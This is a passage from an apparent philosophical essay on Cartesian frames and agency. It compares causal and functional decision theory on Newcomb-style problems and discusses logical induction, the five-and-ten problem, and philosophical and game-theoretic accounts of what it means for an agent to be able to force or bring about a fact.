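| **two-box** | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Each row now contains the same two worlds as when the columns were "full" and "empty", so the agent again has the same seven ensurable facts and doesn't control box B. This is true even if the predictor errs only once in a million times. Pace's measure therefore jumps from no control over the box to full control when the predictor becomes perfect, which seems a poor description of the change.

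If the prediction is right 99% of the time whichever option the agent picks, one-boxing pays $990,000 on average and two-boxing pays $11,000. But if the columns are "full" and "empty", with probabilities that don't depend on the choice, two-boxing pays $1,000 more on average, whatever those probabilities are.

### Causal and functional decision theory

Under causal decision theory, an agent compares what its acts would cause and holds everything else fixed. The predictor has gone, so taking a box can't cause money to appear in it. This is why the columns are "full" and "empty".

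Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue in *Functional Decision Theory* that an agent should instead treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and ask which output would lead to the best result. The predictor's model of the agent computes the same function. They compare the agent and the model to calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048 although neither influences the other. If the agent's function gave a different output, both the choice and the prediction would be different. On this view, the prediction belongs in the cells of the table, where it can vary with the row.

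Correlation alone isn't enough for this. In the imaginary smoking lesion case, a lesion makes people love smoking and also usually gives them cancer. Smoking itself is harmless. The lesion doesn't compute anything about the agent's decision, so Yudkowsky and Soares hold it fixed, as a causal theorist would. Their theory and causal decision theory therefore both recommend smoking for someone who enjoys it. Evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news, recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem but not smoking here.

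Choosing a frame therefore means either accepting the causal theorist's answer, by labeling the columns "full" and "empty", or rejecting it, by drawing the single column. Demski and Garrabrant say more generally that once we have divided the universe into an agent and a remainder with an agent-shaped hole in it, we have done "most of the work" of solving a decision problem.

The disagreement is sharper if box B is transparent too. The predictor now fills it only if she expects the agent to leave box A behind on seeing box B full. The agent has four policies, one for each way of responding to a full box and an empty one. With the columns "full" and "empty", the agent is like the traveller at the window and observes whether the box is full. With a perfect predictor built in, the table has one column:

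| Policy | Result |
|---|---|
| **one-box either way** | $1,000,000 |
| **one-box if full, two-box if empty** | $1,000,000 |
| **two-box if full, one-box if empty** | $0 |
| **two-box either way** | $1,000 |

Here the agent controls whether the box is full, so by Garrabrant's theorem it doesn't count as observing this, even though it sees the money. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the practical consequence that an agent who sees a million dollars in box B should still leave the thousand behind. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a related paper, describes their theory as a generalization of Wei Dai's "updateless" decision theory. The name fits because the agent still includes the possibility of an empty box in its calculation after seeing a full one.

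### The causal theorist's reply

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He asks us to imagine that box B is empty. It's a normal box, and nothing the agent does affects what is in it, so someone who took only that box would get nothing. He grants that if the predictor is very reliable, "if you took only box B, you would get a million" is true on one reading, but he doesn't think that is the usual reading.

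Schwarz also gives the example of someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. Under functional decision theory, the person should refuse, because blackmailers who can predict people tend not to target those who would refuse. Schwarz answers that the person is already being blackmailed, and "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." In terms of a Cartesian frame, he is claiming that no row leads to a world where the person isn't blackmailed.

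Yudkowsky and Soares think the causal theorist's view is the odder one when the predictor is perfect. A causal agent who took both boxes will say that one-boxing would have left them with nothing, which describes a perfect predictor making a mistake. This is a fair complaint about the table with columns "full" and "empty", since the problem rules out the worlds in the $0 and $1,001,000 cells. But the functional theorist also needs an impossible world to fill in their table. If the agent's decision function outputs "one-box", it does so of logical necessity, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree that it can't output "two-box" in any possible world.

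Both sides agree that the agent has power over the box's contents before the predictor makes her prediction. If the agent could make a binding promise to one-box at that point, causal decision theory would recommend it, because the promise would cause the predictor to fill the box. They disagree about whether the agent still has that power after the predictor has left. The essay *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* objects that a decision theory should tell us which decisions are wise, not which dispositions are good to have or how to program an AI. A reader replied that this objection wins the argument by definition.

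The same essay describes an argument for one-boxing that doesn't require the agent to have power over logic. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent can't be sure it isn't the simulation. If it is the simulation, then choosing one box causes the predictor to fill box B, in the ordinary sense of "causes".

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* also argues that the theory sometimes recommends an option that is certain to be worse than another, as seems to happen when the agent leaves behind $1,000 that it can see. It further argues that the theory fails to recommend one-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem. For instance, the predictor might rely on statistics about people of the agent's age, in which case she would not be computing the agent's function.

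If functional decision theorists are right, Pace's extension to logic holds for a narrow class of facts, namely what an agent's own decision procedure outputs and whatever depends on that output. I find the causal decision theorists' reply more convincing when the predictor is only fairly good than when she is nearly perfect, but Cartesian frames can't show which side is right.

Even functional decision theory doesn't always favour fighting a constraint. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, Death tells a man in Damascus that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, and Death has perfectly predicted which he will do and will be waiting there. A functional agent sees that he will die either way, and stays to save the money. A causal agent treats Death's location as independent of his choice, so he reasons as if he could break the constraint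 that they end up in the same city. Whichever city he leans towards, the other looks safer, and under one standard way of resolving this he flees about half the time, spending $1,000 without escaping. He would also decline to pay $1 for a truly random coin that Death couldn't predict, although it would give him a real 50% chance of living, because he already evaluates his options as if he had that chance.

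### Probabilities without "what if"

A functional agent has to work out what would follow if its decision function gave a different output from the one it actually gives. This resembles Pace's idea of imagining a logical fact to be false. Nobody has a satisfactory method for doing this, which Yudkowsky and Soares call the main drawback of their theory. Their formula assumes that the agent has been given a diagram of how changing one logical fact would change everything else. *Cheating Death in Damascus* also says that a full version of the theory will need an account of such suppositions and of when two algorithms are similar.

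Schwarz doubts that such an account can be given. When mathematicians suppose something false, they accept whatever follows from it, and everything follows from a contradiction. If the function really outputs "one-box", then supposing that it outputs "two-box" implies that box B is empty, that it is full, and that it contains a round square. He suggests that the agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who two-boxes", which is false but not impossible. The agent would then have power over what kind of agent it is, but not over logical facts.

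Logical induction helps with part of this. The method treats each mathematical statement as a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and uses the share's price as the statement's probability. A slow process keeps proving theorems as trading continues. Garrabrant and his co-authors require, roughly, that no trading strategy a computer can work out in a reasonable time makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. They found an algorithm that meets this requirement, though it is far too slow to use. If there is no quick way to predict the digits of pi, the algorithm learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a distant digit is a 7.

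The method also gives an exact meaning to "worlds that an agent can't yet rule out". Each such world assigns true or false to every statement, consistent with the theorems proved so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Worlds where Dina's digit is odd and worlds where it is even both remain possible until a proof rules out one kind. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that even statements that can never be proved or disproved can keep a probability above zero.

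But assigning a probability to a statement doesn't give a reasoner power over it. Dina can use a price of 50 cents to decide how to bet on the digit, but the price doesn't affect what the digit is. The exceptions are statements about the reasoner itself. Garrabrant and colleagues discuss one that amounts to "my price today is below 50 cents". Whoever sets the price determines whether the statement is true, in much the same sense as an agent determines the output of its own decision function.

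Logical induction also doesn't determine what would follow if a false statement were true. In 1993, a mathematician asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false would have described consequences for elliptic curves. After the proof in 1994, the strictly logical answer is that 1 would equal 2. The earlier answer seems better, and a logical inductor probably gives similarly reasonable answers while a statement is still undecided. But Garrabrant and his co-authors have no guarantee of this, and in the limit the probability of a disproved statement falls to zero.

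### Proving that the ten is worthless

The five-and-ten problem shows that an agent can choose badly without a good account of "what if". Demski and Garrabrant's proof-searching agent knows its own program and that it will get whichever bill it takes. It looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten.

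In the proof that leads the agent to take the five, let P be the sentence "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it, and takes the five because 5 is greater than 0.
2. The agent then gets 5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the ten, so the second half is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's own logic can prove this much.
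4. Löb's theorem states that if a logical system can prove "if P has a proof, P is true", then it can prove P. So P does have a proof, and an agent with enough time finds it and takes the five.

A sensible frame for this problem has $5 in the row for taking the five and $10 in the row for taking the ten. The agent has in effect put $0 in the row for the ten, and logic gives no way to correct that entry, because no logically possible world belongs in that row.

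This agent does consider taking the ten, but it is wrong about what would happen next. It never takes the ten, so it never finds out. So imagining a logical fact to be false doesn't give an agent power unless the agent also imagines the right consequences.

Making an agent uncertain about its own action often doesn't help. An agent that almost always turns left may believe that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and so avoid turning right for fear of being insane. Making the agent act at random now and then would show it what each option leads to when chosen at random, but a settled habit can have different results. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read its program. The interviewer might overlook a rare random theft, but not a general willingness to steal.

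People don't seem to have this trouble. Someone who knows they will take the ten can still see that taking the five would have given them five dollars, perhaps because they reason only about the money, without reasoning about themselves. Demski and Garrabrant say we don't yet understand how people do this.

### Logical time

In a footnote to *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant suggests that a general description of a computation might come "earlier", in some kind of logical time, than the computation's exact details. He also doubts that the world divides into a single "true" set of variables, because of problems like "agent simulates predictor", a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to run through the predictor's reasoning and learn her prediction before choosing. He doesn't argue for either idea in the footnote.

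The two descriptions may fit together like this. In the detailed description, the agent works out the prediction before choosing, so it can condition its choice on the prediction. But the predictor may have relied only on the general fact that this agent one-boxes, in which case the prediction depends on that fact. The prediction is observable in the first description and controllable in the second, and no frame with at least one column can make it both. We can't get the second description by leaving details out of the first, because a coarser table never gives an agent control over a fact that it didn't control before. We would have to divide the world into variables differently.

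## Is being able to force a fact the same as being able to bring it about?

Philosophers and logicians were analysing sentences like "she can hit the bull's-eye" long before Garrabrant published Cartesian frames, and some reached almost the same definition of ability. Their examples show why "some row, all columns" describes ability better than plain possibility does. In some of these examples, an agent can force a fact without bringing it about in any ordinary sense.

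### Kenny's dart and Kenny's cards

The simplest theory treats "can" as a kind of possibility. A person can do something if they do it in at least one possible world that fits the relevant facts. In a frame, a fact would then be within an agent's power if it held in at least one cell.

The philosopher Anthony Kenny (1976) argued in *Human abilities and dynamic modalities* that ability doesn't obey the same formal rules as possibility. Suppose a hopeless darts player hits the bull's-eye once. Whatever is actual is possible, so if ability followed the same rules, she would have the ability to hit the bull's-eye. But one lucky throw doesn't show that she has that ability.

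Kenny's other objection concerns the word "or". If it is possible that A or B is true, then it is possible that A is true or possible that B is true. According to *Dynamic Modality in a Possible Worlds Framework* (2012), an essay on the dispute, this law holds in every standard possible-worlds account, whichever worlds the account treats as relevant. But someone with a deck of cards face down can pick a card that is red or black on request, and can't pick a red one on request or a black one on request. With just two cards, one of each colour, the frame is:

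| | red card on the left | black card on the left |
|---|---|---|
| **take the left card** | red | black |
| **take the right card** | black | red |
| **take neither** | none | none |

Taking either card guarantees that the person draws a red or black card, and taking neither guarantees that they don't, so they control whether they draw a card. But no row guarantees a particular color. Similarly, the row "throw" contains a hit in the columns where the dart player's arm happens to move well and a miss in the others, so a hit isn't ensurable even when she gets one.

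Mark Brown had proposed this solution in 1988, in *On the logic of ability*. In his system, someone can bring it about that A if there is a relevant cluster of worlds "at every world of which A is true". A cluster contains the different ways one action might turn out, so it corresponds to a row. "There is a cluster" resembles possibility and "at every world" resembles necessity, which is why neither notion is enough alone. Brown also has a weaker operator for what someone *might* bring about, which requires only that A be true at some world in some relevant cluster. In this sense, the darts player might hit the bull's-eye and the card player might draw red.

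Boylan (2019), in *Abilities and success*, attributes an equivalent formula to John Horty and Nuel Belnap, but thinks it can't be right. People accept that someone who hit the bull's-eye was able to hit it, and that someone who can't hit it won't. But if they know that someone will draw either red or black, they don't conclude that the person can draw red or can draw black. Under the formula, all three inferences hold in exactly the same circumstances, namely when some available action leads to the actual world and no other.

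We can use frames to reply to the past-tense case. Once the dart has landed, we know which column was actual and can delete the rest, leaving a smaller table in which throwing guarantees a hit. So "she was able to hit it" may be true of the smaller table even though "she can hit it" was false of the larger one. This doesn't help with "if she can't, she won't", because facts that an agent can't force often come true anyway.

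### Having a good reply to every move

Game theorists have a close relative of Garrabrant's list of ensurable facts. In 1982, Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg introduced effectivity functions, which list the sets of outcomes that each group of players can force. There are two versions. A group is α-effective for S if it has a plan that leads to S whatever the others do. It is β-effective for S if, whatever the others do, it has some reply that leads to S. If we treat the environment as the other player, the definitions are:

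α-effective: ∃a ∀e (a·e ∈ S)

β-effective: ∀e ∃a (a·e ∈ S)

"Ensurable" means α-effective. The blind traveller is α-effective for seven facts and β-effective for nine. The two extra facts are "umbrella if and only if rain" and its negation. For each of these, the traveller has a row that works in each kind of weather, but no single row that works in both.

The traveller at the window can also ensure nine facts. This is because an agent that sees the column first, and has a row for every combination of replies, can ensure S exactly when every column contains a world in S, which is the definition of β-effective. Turning Kenny's cards face up makes red ensurable for the same reason.

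Ordinary speech seems to allow both versions. In *Ability and Possibility*, Schwarz argues that ability statements have a weak reading, on which an accidental performance is enough, and a strong reading, on which it isn't. Someone who doesn't know the combination of a safe can open it in the weak sense, since they can dial the right number, but not in the strong sense. Pace's word "force" fits the strong reading, but many claims about power concern what a person could do if somebody told them how, and the list of ensurable facts leaves those out.

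Marc Pauly's coalition logic, from the early 2000s, expresses α-effectivity in a formal language. The formula [C]φ means that the coalition C can force φ to be true. In this logic, if one group can force φ and another group with no members in common can force ψ, then together they can force both. For example, Ann can force her switch up and Bo can force his up, so together they can force both up. A single agent that can force φ and can also force ψ can't always force both at once.

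Pauly starts from a game that specifies what every combination of choices produces, so Ann and Bo can together force their switches to match even if the outcomes record only "match" and "mismatch". Garrabrant's tensor is built only from Ann's table and Bo's table. In that case it added a spurious column, and the pair lost this power. Coalition logic can also express nested powers, such as "Ann can force a situation in which Bo can force the lamp on". A frame would need a separate table for Bo's later choice.

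However, a frame contains more than a list of what each side can force. Any list of facts that includes W, excludes the empty set, and includes every weaker version of each fact on it is the exact list of ensurable facts for some frame. One such frame has a row for each fact on the list and a column for each way of picking one world from every fact. Each cell contains the world that the column picks from the row's fact, so each row contains exactly the worlds in its fact. But such a list could belong to many different frames, and an effectivity function doesn't distinguish Ann, whose choice affects one switch, from Cleo, whose choice affects two.

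### Powers that make no difference

Brown's logic and Garrabrant's definition both imply that anyone who can force a fact can force whatever follows from it. *Dynamic Modality in a Possible Worlds Framework* argues against this principle with an example that resembles one by the philosopher Benjamin Schnieder. Susan, a good shot, stands with a gun in front of Tim, the last Tasmanian tiger, so she can bring it about that the species is extinct. It follows from the species being extinct that every Tasmanian tiger other than Tim is dead, so the principle implies that she can bring that about too, although those tigers died before she arrived.

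In a frame for Susan's choice, "every other tiger is dead" holds in every cell, so it is inevitable and therefore ensurable. But nobody would say she can bring it about, so forcing a fact in Garrabrant's sense isn't the same as bringing it about.

The deliberative version of Horty and Belnap's 1995 logic of "seeing to it that" excludes this case. In it, an agent sees to it that S if its choice guarantees S *and* S could have turned out false. In a frame, an agent can see to it that S if some row lies inside S and at least one cell lies outside it. These are the facts that are ensurable but not inevitable. Control requires a whole row outside S, rather than just one cell.

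An example from the Alignment Newsletter shows the difference. Alice and Bob can each press a big red button, and the world records only whether anyone has pressed it:

| Alice | Bob presses | Bob doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **press** | pressed | pressed |
| **don't press** | pressed | not pressed |

Alice can guarantee that the button gets pressed, and it might not have been, but she can't guarantee that it stays unpressed. The three tests give these results:

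| Agent and fact | Some row guarantees it | It could also be false | Another row guarantees it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susan: every other tiger is dead | yes | no | no |
| Alice: somebody presses the button | yes | yes | no |
| Blind traveller: carries an umbrella | yes | yes | yes |

Most people would say that Alice can bring it about that somebody presses the button, but not that it is up to her *whether* anybody does. The deliberative test matches "can bring it about", and control matches "up to her whether". For the blind traveller, the number of facts drops from seven to six under the deliberative test and to two under control. For the traveller threatened by the meteor, it drops from nine to eight under the deliberative test and to zero under control. If the table has only one column, the two stricter tests agree, because each row is a single cell and so any cell outside S is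 a whole row outside S.

The deliberative test still doesn't require the agent to make a difference to what actually happens. If Alice and Bob both press the button, each sees to it that somebody presses it, even though the other's press would have been enough. The test requires the fact to be false in some cell, but that cell may be in a column other than the actual one.

Horty and Belnap also assign choices to moments in time, and an agent's different choices at one moment never lead to the same complete history. Such choices are like rows with no world in common, which give an agent control, so an agent with at least two choices always controls something. Their theory has no equivalent of the traveller who loses all control because of the meteor, since a traveller who is never born has no moment at which to choose.

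The essay's second argument against the principle is less convincing. Suppose I can move my arm from point a to point b, but can't control any shorter movement. Moving from a to b involves moving from a to c, a point in between, so by the principle I can move my arm from a to c. I think this sounds false only because "move my arm from a to c" suggests stopping there. If the worlds are "stays at a", "stops at c" and "reaches b", the principle implies only that I can ensure my arm gets at least as far as c, which is true, and not that I can ensure it stops there.

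### Skilled people who sometimes fail

Forcing a fact requires guaranteeing it, which is a demanding standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) mentions hitting a Major League fastball as an ability. Even excellent batters fail more often than they succeed, so no realistic table for a batter has a row that guarantees a hit. By Garrabrant's definition, a star batter and someone who has never held a bat are equally unable to force a hit.

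One reply is to delete the columns where something unusual goes wrong. Schwarz, in *The Mystery of Agency*, suggests that people do this all the time. When we say what someone can do, we ignore far-fetched possibilities such as a sudden seizure, and our claim becomes false if somebody draws attention to them. This works for the seizure, but not for the columns where the batter simply misses. If we could ignore those, we could also ignore the hopeless darts player's bad throws, and she would count as being as able as a champion. Schwarz adds that we may never ignore the actual world. So if a fine tennis player misses an easy serve, we would have to say that she couldn't have landed it, which seems wrong.

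The encyclopedia distinguishes general from specific abilities, but this helps with a different problem from the batter's, since he can fail even when he has everything he needs. A trained tennis player standing at the service line with a racquet and a ball has the specific ability to serve. If she is miles from the court without a racquet, she has only the general ability. A frame describes one situation, so its list of ensurable facts is closer to specific ability. We could represent a general ability by a collection of frames for various situations. This would fit a proposal, which the encyclopedia attributes to John Maier, that having a general ability means having the specific ability in a certain range of circumstances.

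According to the conditional analysis, the best-known philosophical theory of ability, someone can do a thing if and only if they would do it if they tried. Success doesn't have to be guaranteed. In a frame, this means checking only the entry in the row "try" and the actual column. The batter can therefore hit exactly the pitches he would hit if he tried. But the darts player also meets this condition whenever her arm happens to be about to move well, so the conditional analysis brings back Kenny's problem.

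Probability seems a more promising remedy, though the 2021 paper *Cartesian Frames* leaves it to later work. The smallest change to the definition would be to count S as forceable if some row makes it true with at least a chosen probability, such as 0.9. But a row that makes each of two facts 90% likely may not make both 90% likely together, whereas a row that guarantees each fact also guarantees both. Suppose a tennis player lands each serve with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. By this standard she can land either of her next two serves but not both, because the chance of landing both is 81%.

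No single probability of success could be the threshold for ability in every activity. A batter who hits 30% of the time is very good, but a surgeon who succeeds at a routine operation 30% of the time can't perform it. Whether people say someone has an ability probably depends on how much better that person does than others would, or than they would do without trying. A frame for one person doesn't contain the comparison with others.

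### Where do the rows come from?

Garrabrant takes an agent's ability to "freely choose" as basic in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, so we can't use the theory to determine whether an agent really has the options in its table. Jeffrey's definition of an act doesn't help, because it refers to what is within the agent's power, which is what we want to know.

For example, philosophers disagree about whether someone with a severe fear of spiders can choose to touch one. Many say that such a person can't even try, while Schwarz thinks they can but very much don't want to. The person's table has the row "touch the spider" only on Schwarz's view. We have to settle this before drawing the table, and the answer changes how much agency the person has.

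Suppose determinism is true, so that the laws of nature and the distant past together fix everything that happens. Nobody can change the laws or the past, so it seems that the only option anyone has is the one they will take. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen gave this argument its best-known form. If each row had to be consistent with the actual laws and past, every table would have a single row, and nobody would control anything.

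Making the agent's choice random would not restore the missing rows, because a random event, like a coin toss, belongs among the columns with everything else the agent doesn't decide. The rows therefore have to represent choices that are neither determined nor random. Schwarz argues that ordinary thinking about choice contains the same strange idea, and he connects it with three other puzzles.

When we evaluate an option, we consider what would follow from it and ignore what would have caused it, as if the choice came from outside the world. For example, suppose Jack could go to town by bus for £2 or hire a limousine for £2,000. He would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but this is no reason for him to hire it.

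Determinism makes this harder. Suppose somebody asks Jocasta whether the world obeys a particular set of deterministic laws, and she truthfully answers "yes". In a sensible frame, the row for "no" contains a false answer. But no possible world has the same laws and the same past and a different answer from her. If we change the laws so that she can say "no", that answer becomes true. We could change the past instead, but then the same problem arises when she is asked about the past. The cell for "no" therefore needs an impossible world, as some cells in Newcomb's problem did.

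The two remaining puzzles concern what agents know about their options. In an example that Schwarz takes from Frank Jackson, a doctor called Jill has a patient with a minor skin condition. Drug A would relieve it. One of drugs B and C would cure it and the other would kill the patient, and Jill doesn't know which is which:

| | B is the cure | C is the cure |
|---|---|---|
| **give A** | relief | relief |
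| **give B** | cure | death |
| **give C** | death | cure |

Jill should give drug A. Drug B is in fact the cure, so "cure the patient" truly describes something she can do. But if we made that description a row, it would wrongly rank above giving A. To get the right answer, we have to describe each option so that she knows which choice it amounts to.

Even "give drug A" may not qualify, because the package might contain something else. "Open the package" may not either, since her arm might fail. Each doubt adds a column where the action fails, and Schwarz concludes that the only options an agent can be certain of are special acts of trying or "willing". On this view, an agent in a frame that includes every doubt can ensure almost nothing beyond having tried. Schwarz also asks why agents should have perfect knowledge even of their acts of trying.

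Schwarz suggests an answer by describing how one might build a robot. Its program chooses among "motor commands", X₁, X₂ and so on, and each command normally sends a signal down a particular wire. The robot learns by trial and error that X₂ usually raises its left arm, or presses the arm against a wall if one is in the way. It doesn't need to doubt whether X₂ is available, because it has nothing to decide when it is switched off. It is also better off without beliefs about what causes its commands, since these might lead it to choose a command in order to have had a better past. So the robot represents its options as always available and uncaused, even if its circuits are deterministic. He thinks that evolution designed people in roughly this way, and that the picture of free choice is a fiction we may have to "play along with".

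A frame fits this robot well, with its commands as rows, the possible states of its surroundings as columns, and the results in the cells. Garrabrant likewise describes frames as adding a first-person perspective to a set of possible worlds. But if the rows are only a useful fiction, it is less clear that a list of the facts an agent can ensure measures anything real.

I think it still can. An engineer could send each signal from outside, with and without a wall, and record what the arm did. The table would be correct even for signals the program never sends, and it would show how the results depend on the signals, which doesn't require any gap in the laws of nature. Some philosophers would object that this isn't what people mean when they say they could have acted otherwise, and frames don't help settle that dispute.

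### A theory that doesn't find agents

The engineer could make the same kind of table for a thermostat. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who writes the Alignment Newsletter, warns readers not to expect the theory to show them how to find agents in a neural network. He says that frames can't be applied directly to deterministic physical laws, and that they model what agency looks like "from the inside". A frame is suitable for describing the perspective of a part of the world that we already regard as making choices.

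Shah applies this to a neural network, a program whose outputs depend on many adjustable numbers. If we think of the network as "choosing" these numbers, it observes its inputs in Garrabrant's sense, because the numbers can be set to make its outputs depend on its inputs in any way we like.

His overall opinion is favourable. He writes that people in AI safety had long discussed where to draw the line around an agent, but until then had lacked a good formal account. He particularly likes being able to compare different ways of drawing the line and to define "subagent" exactly. One of his tests for a foundational theory is whether someone can explain its main results without difficult notation. He could reconstruct convincing arguments for many of the theorems without reading most of the proofs. However, he left the general definition of a subagent out of his summary because he found it too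 unintuitive.

Garrabrant comes close to answering the warning in his introduction. He asks readers to imagine the real world as one huge static object. Zooming in on parts of it sometimes reveals that the state of one thing determines the state of another, whatever the rest of the world is like. Agency has this form too, since each option leads to a definite result. Garrabrant wants to treat agency as a special case of this structure, which may depend on what we group together or separate.

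This indicates where to look for agents, but it can't distinguish them from light switches, which have the same structure. That may not matter much for Pace's purposes, because he applies the idea to himself and other people, and nobody doubts that people make choices. A test for agents would be more useful for a company, an ant colony or a neural network, where people disagree about whether there is an agent.
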